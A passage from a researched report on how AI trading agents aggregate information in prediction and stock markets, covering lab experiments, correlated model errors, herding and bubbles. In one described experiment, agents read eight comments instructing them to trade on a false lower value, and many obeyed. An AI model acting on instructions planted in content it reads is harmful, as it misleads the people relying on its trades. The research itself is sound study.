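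The agents also revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end, even when they knew that it would last nine rounds. An agent that speaks honestly in round 6 of a nine-round market gives away information that it could still use in round 9. The first two agents were no more open on their own last turns in nine-round markets, when they had nothing left to gain by withholding information. Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents weren't planning ahead.

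Longer markets were no more accurate than short ones. Instructing agents to maximize their profit over the whole market instead of the current round didn't help either. This second result is weak in the hard market, where the test could have missed an improvement even if the instruction had made the typical price perfect. In the very hard market, the test would have detected a large improvement.

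Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier results. Accuracy didn't improve, and the agents became more secretive. The summary covered topics such as which position in the trading order earned the most and whether comments had helped, but not how to infer what another trader knows from a change in price. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that agents could learn to do this from better feedback.

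### What more capable models changed

Galanis measured capability with an index that combines ten sets of tests. The first-wave teams' average scores on this index ranged from 7 to 46. More capable teams did no better in the typical market, but their average errors were lower because they less often drove the price to the wrong extreme.

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. In the table, a market counts as right if its final price was within 0.1 of the true value, and as confidently wrong if it was more than 0.9 away.

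| Market | Wave | Right | Confidently wrong | Within 0.1 of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| Medium | April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 26.4% | 8.3% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Very hard | January | 18.7% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Very hard | April | 16.7% | 10.4% | 66.0% |

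The April models solved the medium market completely. In the very hard market they were right no more often than the January models, but they were confidently wrong much less often, and two-thirds of their prices finished near 0.50. Galanis points out that this failure does traders little harm but is no use to people who want to learn from the price. A price of 0.50 could mean that nobody knows the answer, or that the agents collectively have enough information to work it out but haven't combined it.

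The April results look worse when measured by squared error, which is used in the Brier score. A price fixed at 0.50 would score 0.25. The April models' average scores were worse than that, ranging from 0.255 to 0.358 in the very hard markets and from 0.263 to 0.314 in the hard ones, depending on the number of rounds. In the hard markets, confidently wrong prices outweighed the benefit of being right about half the time.

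An agent that leaves the price at 0.50 may still be reasoning well. The third trader should conclude from the second trader's inaction that C hit its target only if the second trader would have traded had C missed. A confused second trader would also leave the price alone. The sample prompt that Galanis published identifies the other participants only as numbered traders, so an agent had little reason to trust their logic. *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game* (Weber, 2001) makes the same point about people. The textbook solution requires common knowledge that everyone is rational, which Weber calls an extreme assumption.

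The agents' notes suggest a simpler explanation for why their private information doesn't reach the price. According to Galanis, none of the agents seems to have recognized the puzzle, although the models described it fairly accurately when asked about it in a separate session.

### How people do in similar tests

People find this kind of reasoning hard too. Galanis reports that in Weber's experiment, almost everyone behaved as theory predicts in the simplest version of the puzzle, but far fewer did when it required more steps. Kneeland, whom Galanis also cites, used a different game and estimated that 93% of people made rational choices given their own beliefs. Only 44% also acted as if other people were rational and those people expected everyone else to be rational. One more step of this kind reduced the share to 22%. The agents in Galanis's first wave seem to have reached a similar limit.

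A 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder is often cited as proof that people can pool information in laboratory markets. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment's two successful designs with four times as much data and couldn't reproduce the result.

In one of those designs, an asset is worth 50, 240 or 490. Suppose each value is equally likely and the asset is worth 50. Half the traders learn that it isn't worth 240, and so value it at 270 on average. The other half learn that it isn't worth 490, and value it at 145. Anyone who knew that it wasn't worth 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody bids between 270 and 365, a careful trader can conclude that nobody has ruled out 50, so the asset must be worth 50. As in the very hard market, traders have to draw this conclusion from a trade that nobody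 makes. If they miss it, the price would stay at about 270.

Corgnet and colleagues then tried a design in which each possible value had its own contract, and each contract paid the same amount regardless of who held it. Most prediction markets work this way. The prices strongly supported the view that traders were pooling their information. How an exchange divides a question into contracts may therefore matter as much as how clever its traders are. It would be worth testing AI agents on both designs.

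In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) found that prices in human markets took in less than half of traders' private information. This result isn't directly comparable to Galanis's percentages, which count markets that finished near the truth, but it does show that AI agents have a lower standard to match than economic theory suggests.

Real markets may be no better at pooling private information. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, estimates that a single representative investor's information is much more informative than the price. The estimate is indirect because nobody can observe what real investors know.

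AI agents have done better than people in another kind of experiment. Galanis cites work by Henning and colleagues in which language models kept an asset's price close to its fundamental value in a market where human traders reliably produce bubbles. Later work by Saxena and colleagues found that some models produce bubbles too. Traders in such markets can usually calculate the asset's value from the rules, so good results there are weak evidence that agents can discover what others know.

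### What the laboratory leaves out

In Galanis's markets, private information is free and certain, and every agent knows who has information about what. An agent on Polymarket that sees a price jump from 0.40 to 0.55 doesn't know what information the buyer has. The buyer may have seen a new poll, misread the contract or wanted insurance against a loss elsewhere. It should therefore be harder for agents to infer information from prices in real markets than in the experiment.

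Real agents can also look for information, which may reduce their need to infer it. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that small changes in what traders know can stop a contract from being separable. But if traders can buy extra information, then as its cost falls, trading in nearly all contracts eventually pools what they know, and the change is sudden. AI agents make reading and searching cheaper, so this result is an argument in their favor. However, it assumes rational traders and applies only to information that somebody can obtain. An agent may be unable to learn a shop's daily sales, for example, even by reading every public filing.

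The experiment also gives agents the exact probability of each fact. Traders in real markets often don't know the odds, and some avoid bets for that reason. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show, in theory and in an experiment, that such caution can keep the price of even a separable contract from reaching its true value. The opening price, set by a market maker with no information, can then affect the final price. Whether AI agents share this caution is an open question.

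Real money would change which agents take part. In the first wave, the average agent lost £46 per market, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that made money. Owners would probably stop funding the unprofitable agents. This would make the price more accurate if the remaining agents were the ones that best understood other people's trades, and in the experiment more capable agents earned more. But on Polymarket, much of the bots' profit seems to come from timing and from quoting prices, so an agent could do well there without learning to infer anything from others' trades.

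Markets of three agents are also unusually fragile. If only one agent has information about country C and it trades badly, no other agent can supply that information. In a larger market, several traders may have the same information, and in one simulated market the price tracked the true value better as more language-model traders joined. However, the LMSR guarantees every agent an immediate trade at a known price. On an exchange that matches buyers with sellers, an informed agent may have to wait for someone willing to trade, and others may never see what it was prepared to pay.

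Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, and some may handle the very hard market easily. Testing this would require whole markets, with facts that change between runs and a mix of strong and weak agents. The hat puzzle alone wouldn't be enough, because the January models could already describe it. In a market, an agent has to recognize the same logic in a series of trades and then judge whether the other traders have recognized it too.

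## Why agreement among similar models is weak evidence

When many AI agents arrive at nearly the same estimate, how strongly their agreement supports it depends on why they agree. An agent may have seen a price or another agent's forecast and moved its own estimate toward it. Even if they never communicate, agents can make the same mistake because they run on the same model, because their models learned from much the same text, or because they have all just read the same news story.

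Hiding the price from agents until they had made their own estimates would prevent copying, including information cascades, in which traders set aside what they know and follow earlier traders. The agents' estimates could still agree because of a common cause, such as similar training.

### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy only to the extent that the forecasters' errors cancel. The effective number of forecasters, N_eff, measures how much canceling to expect. It is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the correlated group's average.

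Suppose that N forecasters each make errors with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread around their mean, and that every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. To find the variance of their average error, add up N individual variances and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

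The average of M independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/M. The two variances are equal when M is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N_eff equals N when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is perfect, however large the group. In between, adding forecasters raises N_eff toward a ceiling of 1/ρ, because the denominator is close to Nρ when N is large.

| Error correlation | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Ceiling |
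|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand forecasters worth fewer than ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula for that smaller number comes from survey sampling, where it accounts for ten people from one household giving a pollster less information than ten strangers would.

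The formula leaves out shared errors that are the same on every question. If all the forecasters overestimate every probability by 10 points, the correlation ρ doesn't change, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error.

Suppose ten forecasters, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. The odds that one forecaster is right are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If their errors are independent, each additional forecaster who agrees multiplies the odds by the same amount, so ten give odds of 2.33^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.70, the ten provide only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the odds are 2.33^1.4, or about 3 to 1. The chance that they are right is then about 77%, compared with 70% for one forecaster alone.

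The 3 to 1 figure is a heuristic, because N_eff describes the variance of an average, not the odds that a unanimous vote is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) gives an exact formula for a majority of three, based on a model in which some questions are easy for every forecaster and others mislead them all. Extending that model to ten unanimous forecasters with the same accuracy and correlation gives odds of about 3.6 to 1. A thousand would give about 8 to 1, the same as two or three independent forecasters who agree.

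### Copies of one model

Begin and colleagues ran markets in which the traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. In markets of ten agents, the errors of those trying to answer correctly had an average correlation of 0.70. Some of these markets included agents told to bet against the truth.

When all ten agents were trying to answer correctly, the market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The market's figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the market may have been no worse than one copy, but it was not noticeably better. The number of agents made no clear difference either. With 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and N_eff stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, close to what the formula predicts.

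The agents saw the market price before they traded, so copying could have contributed to this result. Begin and colleagues also ran single agents separately, without a market. The average correlation between runs of the same model was 0.68 across four model families, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Shared training alone can therefore produce most of the effect. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which means that any number of them would be worth at most 2.5 independent forecasters.

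Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity between copies to preference training, in which a language model learns to favor the answers that raters liked better. This stage often comes after developers have trained the model to predict text and, usually, on examples of good answers. The researchers compared versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 model published from before and after preference training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller Tulu 3 model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger.

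A pair of models from Princeton showed a bigger increase, from 0.18 to 0.64. However, the earlier model was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and models that guess at random have uncorrelated errors. Some of the increase may have occurred because copies of the later model were no longer guessing.

The paper's explanation is that preference training pushes a model toward the single kind of answer that raters like best, so each copy gives that answer more often. The experiments support this for copies of one model, but they don't show that preference training makes one company's model more like another's, which would matter more in a market where traders use several models. The conclusion that markets become more uniform as models become better aligned therefore goes beyond the paper's experiments.

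Begin and colleagues also tried three ways to make the agents less alike. Giving them different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Varying their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduced it to 0.45 but lowered accuracy by about four points. Mixing Llama with Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, reduced it to 0.40.

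A lower correlation is not always an improvement, because randomness can make copies of a model disagree without giving any of them new information. Ten people who answer by flipping coins have independent errors and an N_eff of 10, but their average answer is uninformative. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature of every copy to 1.5, N_eff more than doubled to 3.43, but accuracy fell to 62%.

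*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from the rest of the error in 15 small models' rough estimates of quantities. Each model's repeated answers varied independently around its own average, so averaging them removed the random error. But the averages were still wrong, and different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlations between their errors were about 0.65 after extreme questions were given less influence. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

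The 0.70 figure should not be applied directly to a real market. Begin and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so models trained on human writing are especially likely to give the same wrong answers. The agents also had no private information. When agents do have it, combining their answers can be useful even if they are copies of one model.

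### Different companies, similar mistakes

Models from different companies also share many mistakes, so combining them is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. This avoids mistaking shared knowledge for shared error, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right.

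On one leaderboard, with 349 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula for N_eff, because ρ measures whether models make mistakes on the same questions, not whether they make the same mistake.

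More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Having the same developer added only 2 points. But on the larger leaderboard, a shared architecture added about 8 points, a shared developer 7 and high accuracy 5.

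Brand names can also be a poor guide to which models are related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two were connected.

As models improve, the errors they share may make up a larger proportion of the errors they make. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes a model's individual errors faster than the errors it has in common with others. Suppose a weak model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, 10 because of a misconception common to all models and 20 for reasons specific to that model. A stronger model gets 10 wrong, 8 of them because of the misconception. Shared errors have risen from a third of the total to four-fifths, though their number has fallen.

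A price can become more accurate even as the forecasts behind it become more correlated. Suppose ten forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.46. For ten better forecasters, each with an error variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 0.41. The better group is slightly more accurate, although its effective number of independent forecasters (N_eff) is 1.2, compared with 2.2 for the first group. Its accuracy comes from the quality of each forecaster, and agreement within the group adds little evidence.

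Unlike leaderboard questions, which have known answers, markets are about events that have not happened yet. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

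Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything are both 50 points too low whenever an event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated even if neither knows anything about the outcomes. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison would be fair only if earlier researchers had measured errors in the same way. The models were also given only the question and its background text, whereas people might have found different sources for themselves.

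Human traders may not fully solve this problem either. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, people on Metaculus tended to be wrong in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But the correlation is based on only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

Zhang found an even higher correlation in live advice about stocks. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system collected separate daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them in technology. When each model recommended either buying or selling a given stock, all three recommended buying it about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after a fall. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three models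 equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. The majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model's. The majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right five percentage points more often.

When all three models rate a stock "buy," its next move makes them all right or all wrong together. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they would probably have rated a bad stock differently. In calm markets, stocks with three "buy" ratings rose over the following month 62% of the time, compared with 53% for all stocks in the sample.

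The sample probably overstates how often the models agree. It excludes cases in which at least one model advised holding the stock or gave no advice, leaving 189. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, far more often than the other two. The results also come from one author's system and a period with a single large fall in prices.

An average correlation can hide the worst outcome, in which every model is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that all of them got wrong. A standard statistical model using the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer, and the gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each provider. Two groups of agents with the same N_eff can therefore differ in how likely they are to all be wrong together.

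Adding a different model can still help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested models on questions from a Metaculus tournament and found that Grok 4 was the hardest to replace in the best combination. It was only the third most accurate by itself, but its errors had little in common with those of the other models.

### When every agent reads the same commentary

Even quite different models can make the same mistake if they all rely on the same false information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines shared training and shared information in simulated stock trading.

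In the first experiment, seven models each responded to the same 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between the stock's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each trade that the gap could explain and compared the rest. More capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to finance, were more alike in what remained. Sharing a provider made no clear difference. The 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

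The remaining part is not all error. A trader may have good reasons to respond to a trend, and capable models may respond alike because the response is sensible. But whatever these trades have in common does not cancel in the price. Ross and colleagues show this by writing the variance of the average as two parts, which is the earlier formula rearranged:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

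Averaging over more agents shrinks the part of the variance that is independent between them, but not the part they share. In the experiment, the variance for one model was 0.021, of which 0.010 was shared. Averaging any number of such models would therefore reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

The researchers then simulated a market for a single stock whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained copies of one model, traders that bought and sold at random, or a mixture of both. As AI agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely for all three models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). With only AI agents trading, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1.

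Acting alike helped here because the agents all pushed the price in the right direction. But the simulation gave each agent an imprecise figure for the value, so they did not have to discover it themselves. Outperforming random traders is also a low standard.

In a third experiment, the agents also read eight comments in every round. When the comments were general and conflicting, every trade by the agents still moved the price toward the true value. In other markets, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that believed these comments would value the stock at less than 100 and sell when it should have bought. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times the gap in markets of random traders.

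With the false comments, only 68% of the Gemini agents' trades and 54% of the Haiku agents' trades moved the price in the right direction. The figure for Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, was 42%. Three models are too few to show that capability caused the difference.

Because the comments included an instruction, the agents may have been obeying as well as reasoning badly. Ross and colleagues didn't test people, who might also have believed eight unanimous comments. But the experiment does show a limit to mixing models. If every agent reads the same false report, variety among the models may not help much. Correcting the price takes traders who have other information or a reason to doubt the report.

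### What happened to share prices during ChatGPT outages

Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT outages to detect trading that depended on the chatbot. Outages can also help show whether ChatGPT makes investors more alike. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting 16 minutes to six and a half hours. It compares each stock's trading during an outage with its trading at the same times on the five previous trading days.

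| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of trades by individual investors | Down 6.3% |
| Differences of opinion about a stock, inferred from turnover | Up on all three measures |
| Share of price movements within an industry explained by the main common factor | From 20.8% to 14.1% |
| The same share across the whole market | From 17.0% to 11.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | Down 12.1% |
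| Industry-wide volatility | Down 20.6% |
| Market-wide volatility | Down 27.5% |

Stocks therefore moved together less when ChatGPT was unavailable, and their shared volatility fell most in percentage terms. He concludes that ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar views. Mistakes that would otherwise cancel out then become a risk that investors can't avoid by holding many different stocks.

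The study also examines whether the similar trading was well informed. Informed selling should lower a price and keep it low, so a recovery suggests that the sellers overreacted. On normal days, returns were lower for about 15 minutes after heavy selling by individual investors, then higher over the next three to five days. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, which the study interprets as evidence that ChatGPT contributes to overreaction. Outages weakened the pattern less for companies with a lot of recent news, where ChatGPT had more material to draw on and may have given more varied answers.

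This is the most direct field evidence of AI making investors more alike, but the argument has several weaknesses. It uses unusual trading volume to measure differences of opinion, and volume can rise for other reasons. Most of the changes in the selling pattern only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance. The clearest change in buying pointed the other way, since purchases made during outages were followed by lower returns three days later.

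The study's 1.56 million observations also make its evidence about the whole market look stronger than it is. All stocks experience the same market conditions during an outage, so for market-wide volatility the sample is closer to 21 events. The study's statistical tests allow for some of this overlap, but a few unusually calm days could still have a large effect on the results. A 6% drop in individual investors' trades also seems too small to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter by itself. Professional investors who used ChatGPT lost access at the same time, which may explain some of the change.

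He also acknowledges that he couldn't observe what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered or which accounts belonged to its users, and that the study covers one chatbot and only stocks that individual investors trade actively. Some people may have switched to another chatbot during an outage, which would make the true effects larger than the estimates.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, took calmer prices during outages as a sign of less informed trading, and found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* likewise found signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. In its theoretical model, AI use at first makes a market more efficient by helping traders understand information. As use spreads, their errors become more correlated, and efficiency eventually falls. The findings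 of Cheng and colleagues and those of He could therefore both be right, and we can't tell from the outages how close the market was to that turning point.

### When every trader has the best model

Similar traders also compete away their own advantage. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with the minority game, a standard model of situations where agents gain by differing from the crowd. In each round, 11 agents choose side A or side B at the same time. Agents on the less popular side gain a point, and the rest lose one. Before choosing, each agent sees which side won the last three rounds, along with its own recent choices and score.

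Some of the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more capable model, and the others on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent outscored the Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 points per round. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents by 0.33 points. The Pro agents tended to follow the same rule, and with six of them, the side they favored was likely to be the crowded one.

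When all 11 agents ran on Pro, the correlation between their choices was 0.16, below the 0.22 that the researchers' model predicted and the 0.22 to 0.25 they measured in mixed groups. The Pro agents' choices may therefore have diverged a little when they had only each other to compete with. The agents still lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all the agents ran on Flash-Lite. If all 11 had flipped coins, they would have lost about 0.25.

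Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. The correlation between six Pro agents' choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but these agents still did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Judging by the logs, few choices depended on the random numbers.

This was a small pilot, with one pair of models and one to three runs of each setting. The minority game also has no true value to discover, so the pilot can show that agents choose alike but not that they share a false belief. It is still relevant to whether competition will keep traders different. In a market, an agent earns nothing by repeating an estimate that is already in the price, so its owner has a reason to pay for a different model or for information that others lack. That incentive works only if owners notice that other agents are making the same estimates. The agents in the game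 saw their own losses, but not which models the other players used.

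## How fresh information can stop reaching the price

Agents built on the same model often have little new information to add to a price. Even when a trader has new information or could find it, the price may not reflect it. Traders may copy earlier trades and ignore their own evidence, stop paying for research because others will take the profit, or trade only cautiously on what they know. The market can still look busy, because trading volume doesn't distinguish copied or cautious trades from informative ones.

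### When it pays to ignore your own evidence

In an information cascade, traders ignore their private information and copy earlier traders, which is rational for each of them given what they can see. Banerjee introduced the idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently did the same that year.

Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, and its price stays at 50 cents however many people buy it. Traders act one at a time. Each receives a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier traders' choices but not their tips. A trader who still finds both outcomes equally likely after weighing this information follows their own tip.

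1. The first trader gets a good tip, puts the chance at 70% and buys. Everyone can infer that the tip was good.
2. The second trader also gets a good tip. Each good tip multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds are now about 5.4 to 1, a chance of 84%, and this trader buys too. A bad tip would have canceled the first trader's good one, and the second trader would have sold. Everyone can therefore infer the second tip as well.
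3. The third trader gets a bad tip. Two good tips and a bad one still leave a chance of 70%, so buying at 50 cents is profitable. The third trader ignores the bad tip and buys.

The third trader would have bought with a good tip too, so others learn nothing from this purchase. Every later trader is in the same position. With these numbers, a cascade begins as soon as purchases and sales differ by two. That takes between three and four traders on average, and no later tip has any effect. The crowd ends up on the wrong side about 16% of the time, whereas a simple majority of 100 tips would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

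This result depends on the price being fixed, so it describes ratings and consensus forecasts better than it describes markets. An analyst can copy the consensus as easily after a hundred others have copied it as before. People who worry about their reputations may also copy because they would rather be wrong with others than wrong alone (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990).

### Why a moving price helps

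Now suppose a market maker understands the tips and, after each trade, resets the price to the probability implied by the trades so far.

| Trader | Price before the trade | Trader's estimate after a good tip | Trader's estimate after a bad tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second, after one purchase | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Third, after two purchases | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

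The third trader still puts the chance at 70% after a bad tip, but copying the earlier buyers has become more expensive with each purchase. The contract now costs 84 cents, so the trader sells and reveals the tip. Trades reveal tips at any price q, because a good tip raises a trader's estimate to 0.7q/(0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)), which is always more than q, and a bad tip lowers it to less than q.

A market maker that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) offers extra protection against fresh information failing to reach the price, because traders choose how much to buy. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% stops buying at a lower price than someone who thinks it is 93%, so the amounts they buy can reveal their different opinions even though both are buying.

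Cascades can return if the market maker underestimates how much traders know. Avery and Zemsky (1998) modeled a market in which there may be no news. In one version, there is a 15% chance of news, and when there is news, 95% of traders have a tip about it. The market maker therefore gives each trade only about a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader, and adjusts the price slowly. After two purchases, the price has risen only to about 58 cents. A trader who knows there is news but has a bad tip still values the contract at about 69 cents, and so buys. The price keeps rising slowly until traders act on their own tips again, which ends the cascade.

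### AI agents in a herding experiment

Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether AI agents herd in this kind of market. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The AI agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. At each price, an agent stated what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so the researchers could see whether the agent's private information affected its choice.

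| Decision | Professionals, news certain | AI agents, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI agents, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

The AI agents used their private information more often than the professionals did. When they ignored it and traded, they always traded against the majority.

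The agents' explanations suggest that they avoided herding because they weren't learning from other traders. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and in nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the agent valued it from its own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, whatever had happened before. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales. Two agents said they would buy even after a bad signal, because 30 was more than 15.52. They overlooked what the sales implied about other traders' signals, and their own signals had no effect on their trades. The agents in Galanis's markets also often failed to infer what others knew.

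This resistance to herding may not last once owners ask their agents for profit. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when following the crowd would be profitable, the agents followed it in 47% of their decisions, and their average expected payoff almost quadrupled in the market with uncertain news. The agents were also sensitive to irrelevant details such as color. When good signals were green and bad ones red, the agents would have bought on good news and sold on bad in 99% of decisions. With the colors swapped, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they would have done the reverse.

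Commenting on the study at a Dallas Fed conference, Liu asked in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* what would count as private information for an AI agent in a real market, since almost everything it can read is public. Liu also noted that the results for professionals date from before 2009, and that developers may have trained the models not to herd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress. The study is good evidence that language models don't automatically copy a crowd, but weak evidence about how profit-seeking agents will behave.

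### Forecasting a price that forecasts create

An agent can also know an asset's value and stop acting on it because other agents are acting on something else. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this in a simulated market where six agents forecast a price for 50 rounds. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The agents know both figures, but not the formula that turns their forecasts into a price:

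price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and if every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 200, the price is 193, so a badly inflated forecast nearly comes true. Agents earn points for accuracy and nothing if they miss by more than 7, so an agent that forecasts the asset's correct value earns nothing when the price is 193.

The researchers tested 15 models, each in markets made up only of its own copies. Four (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced a bubble, meaning a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row, in every market. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its markets. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six markets. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models stayed at or very close to 60, and the other seven models avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Models of middling ability seemed most prone to bubbles, because they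 could extrapolate a trend but didn't work out the asset's value.

Mixing models made the results less predictable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of them produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. In the mixed market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

The researchers then placed a single stronger agent, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, the correct value, then switched to following the trend. Gemini did this more successfully by predicting what the other agents would forecast, and earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. But it also made the price swings more extreme, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. Although Gemini earned the most and started with the correct value, it ended up contributing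 none of that information to the price.

These results conflict with *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), in which language models generally kept prices near fundamental value, even in markets that mixed several models. The choice of models and the market rules probably both matter. In *Machine Spirits*, the asset never pays a final amount and the agents earn points only for predicting the next price. A prediction market contract eventually pays out, so a trader who knows better than the crowd can hold it until then. A trader who plans to sell next week is more like Saxena's agents, because the trader's profit depends on what others will pay then.

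### Bots that follow likely insiders

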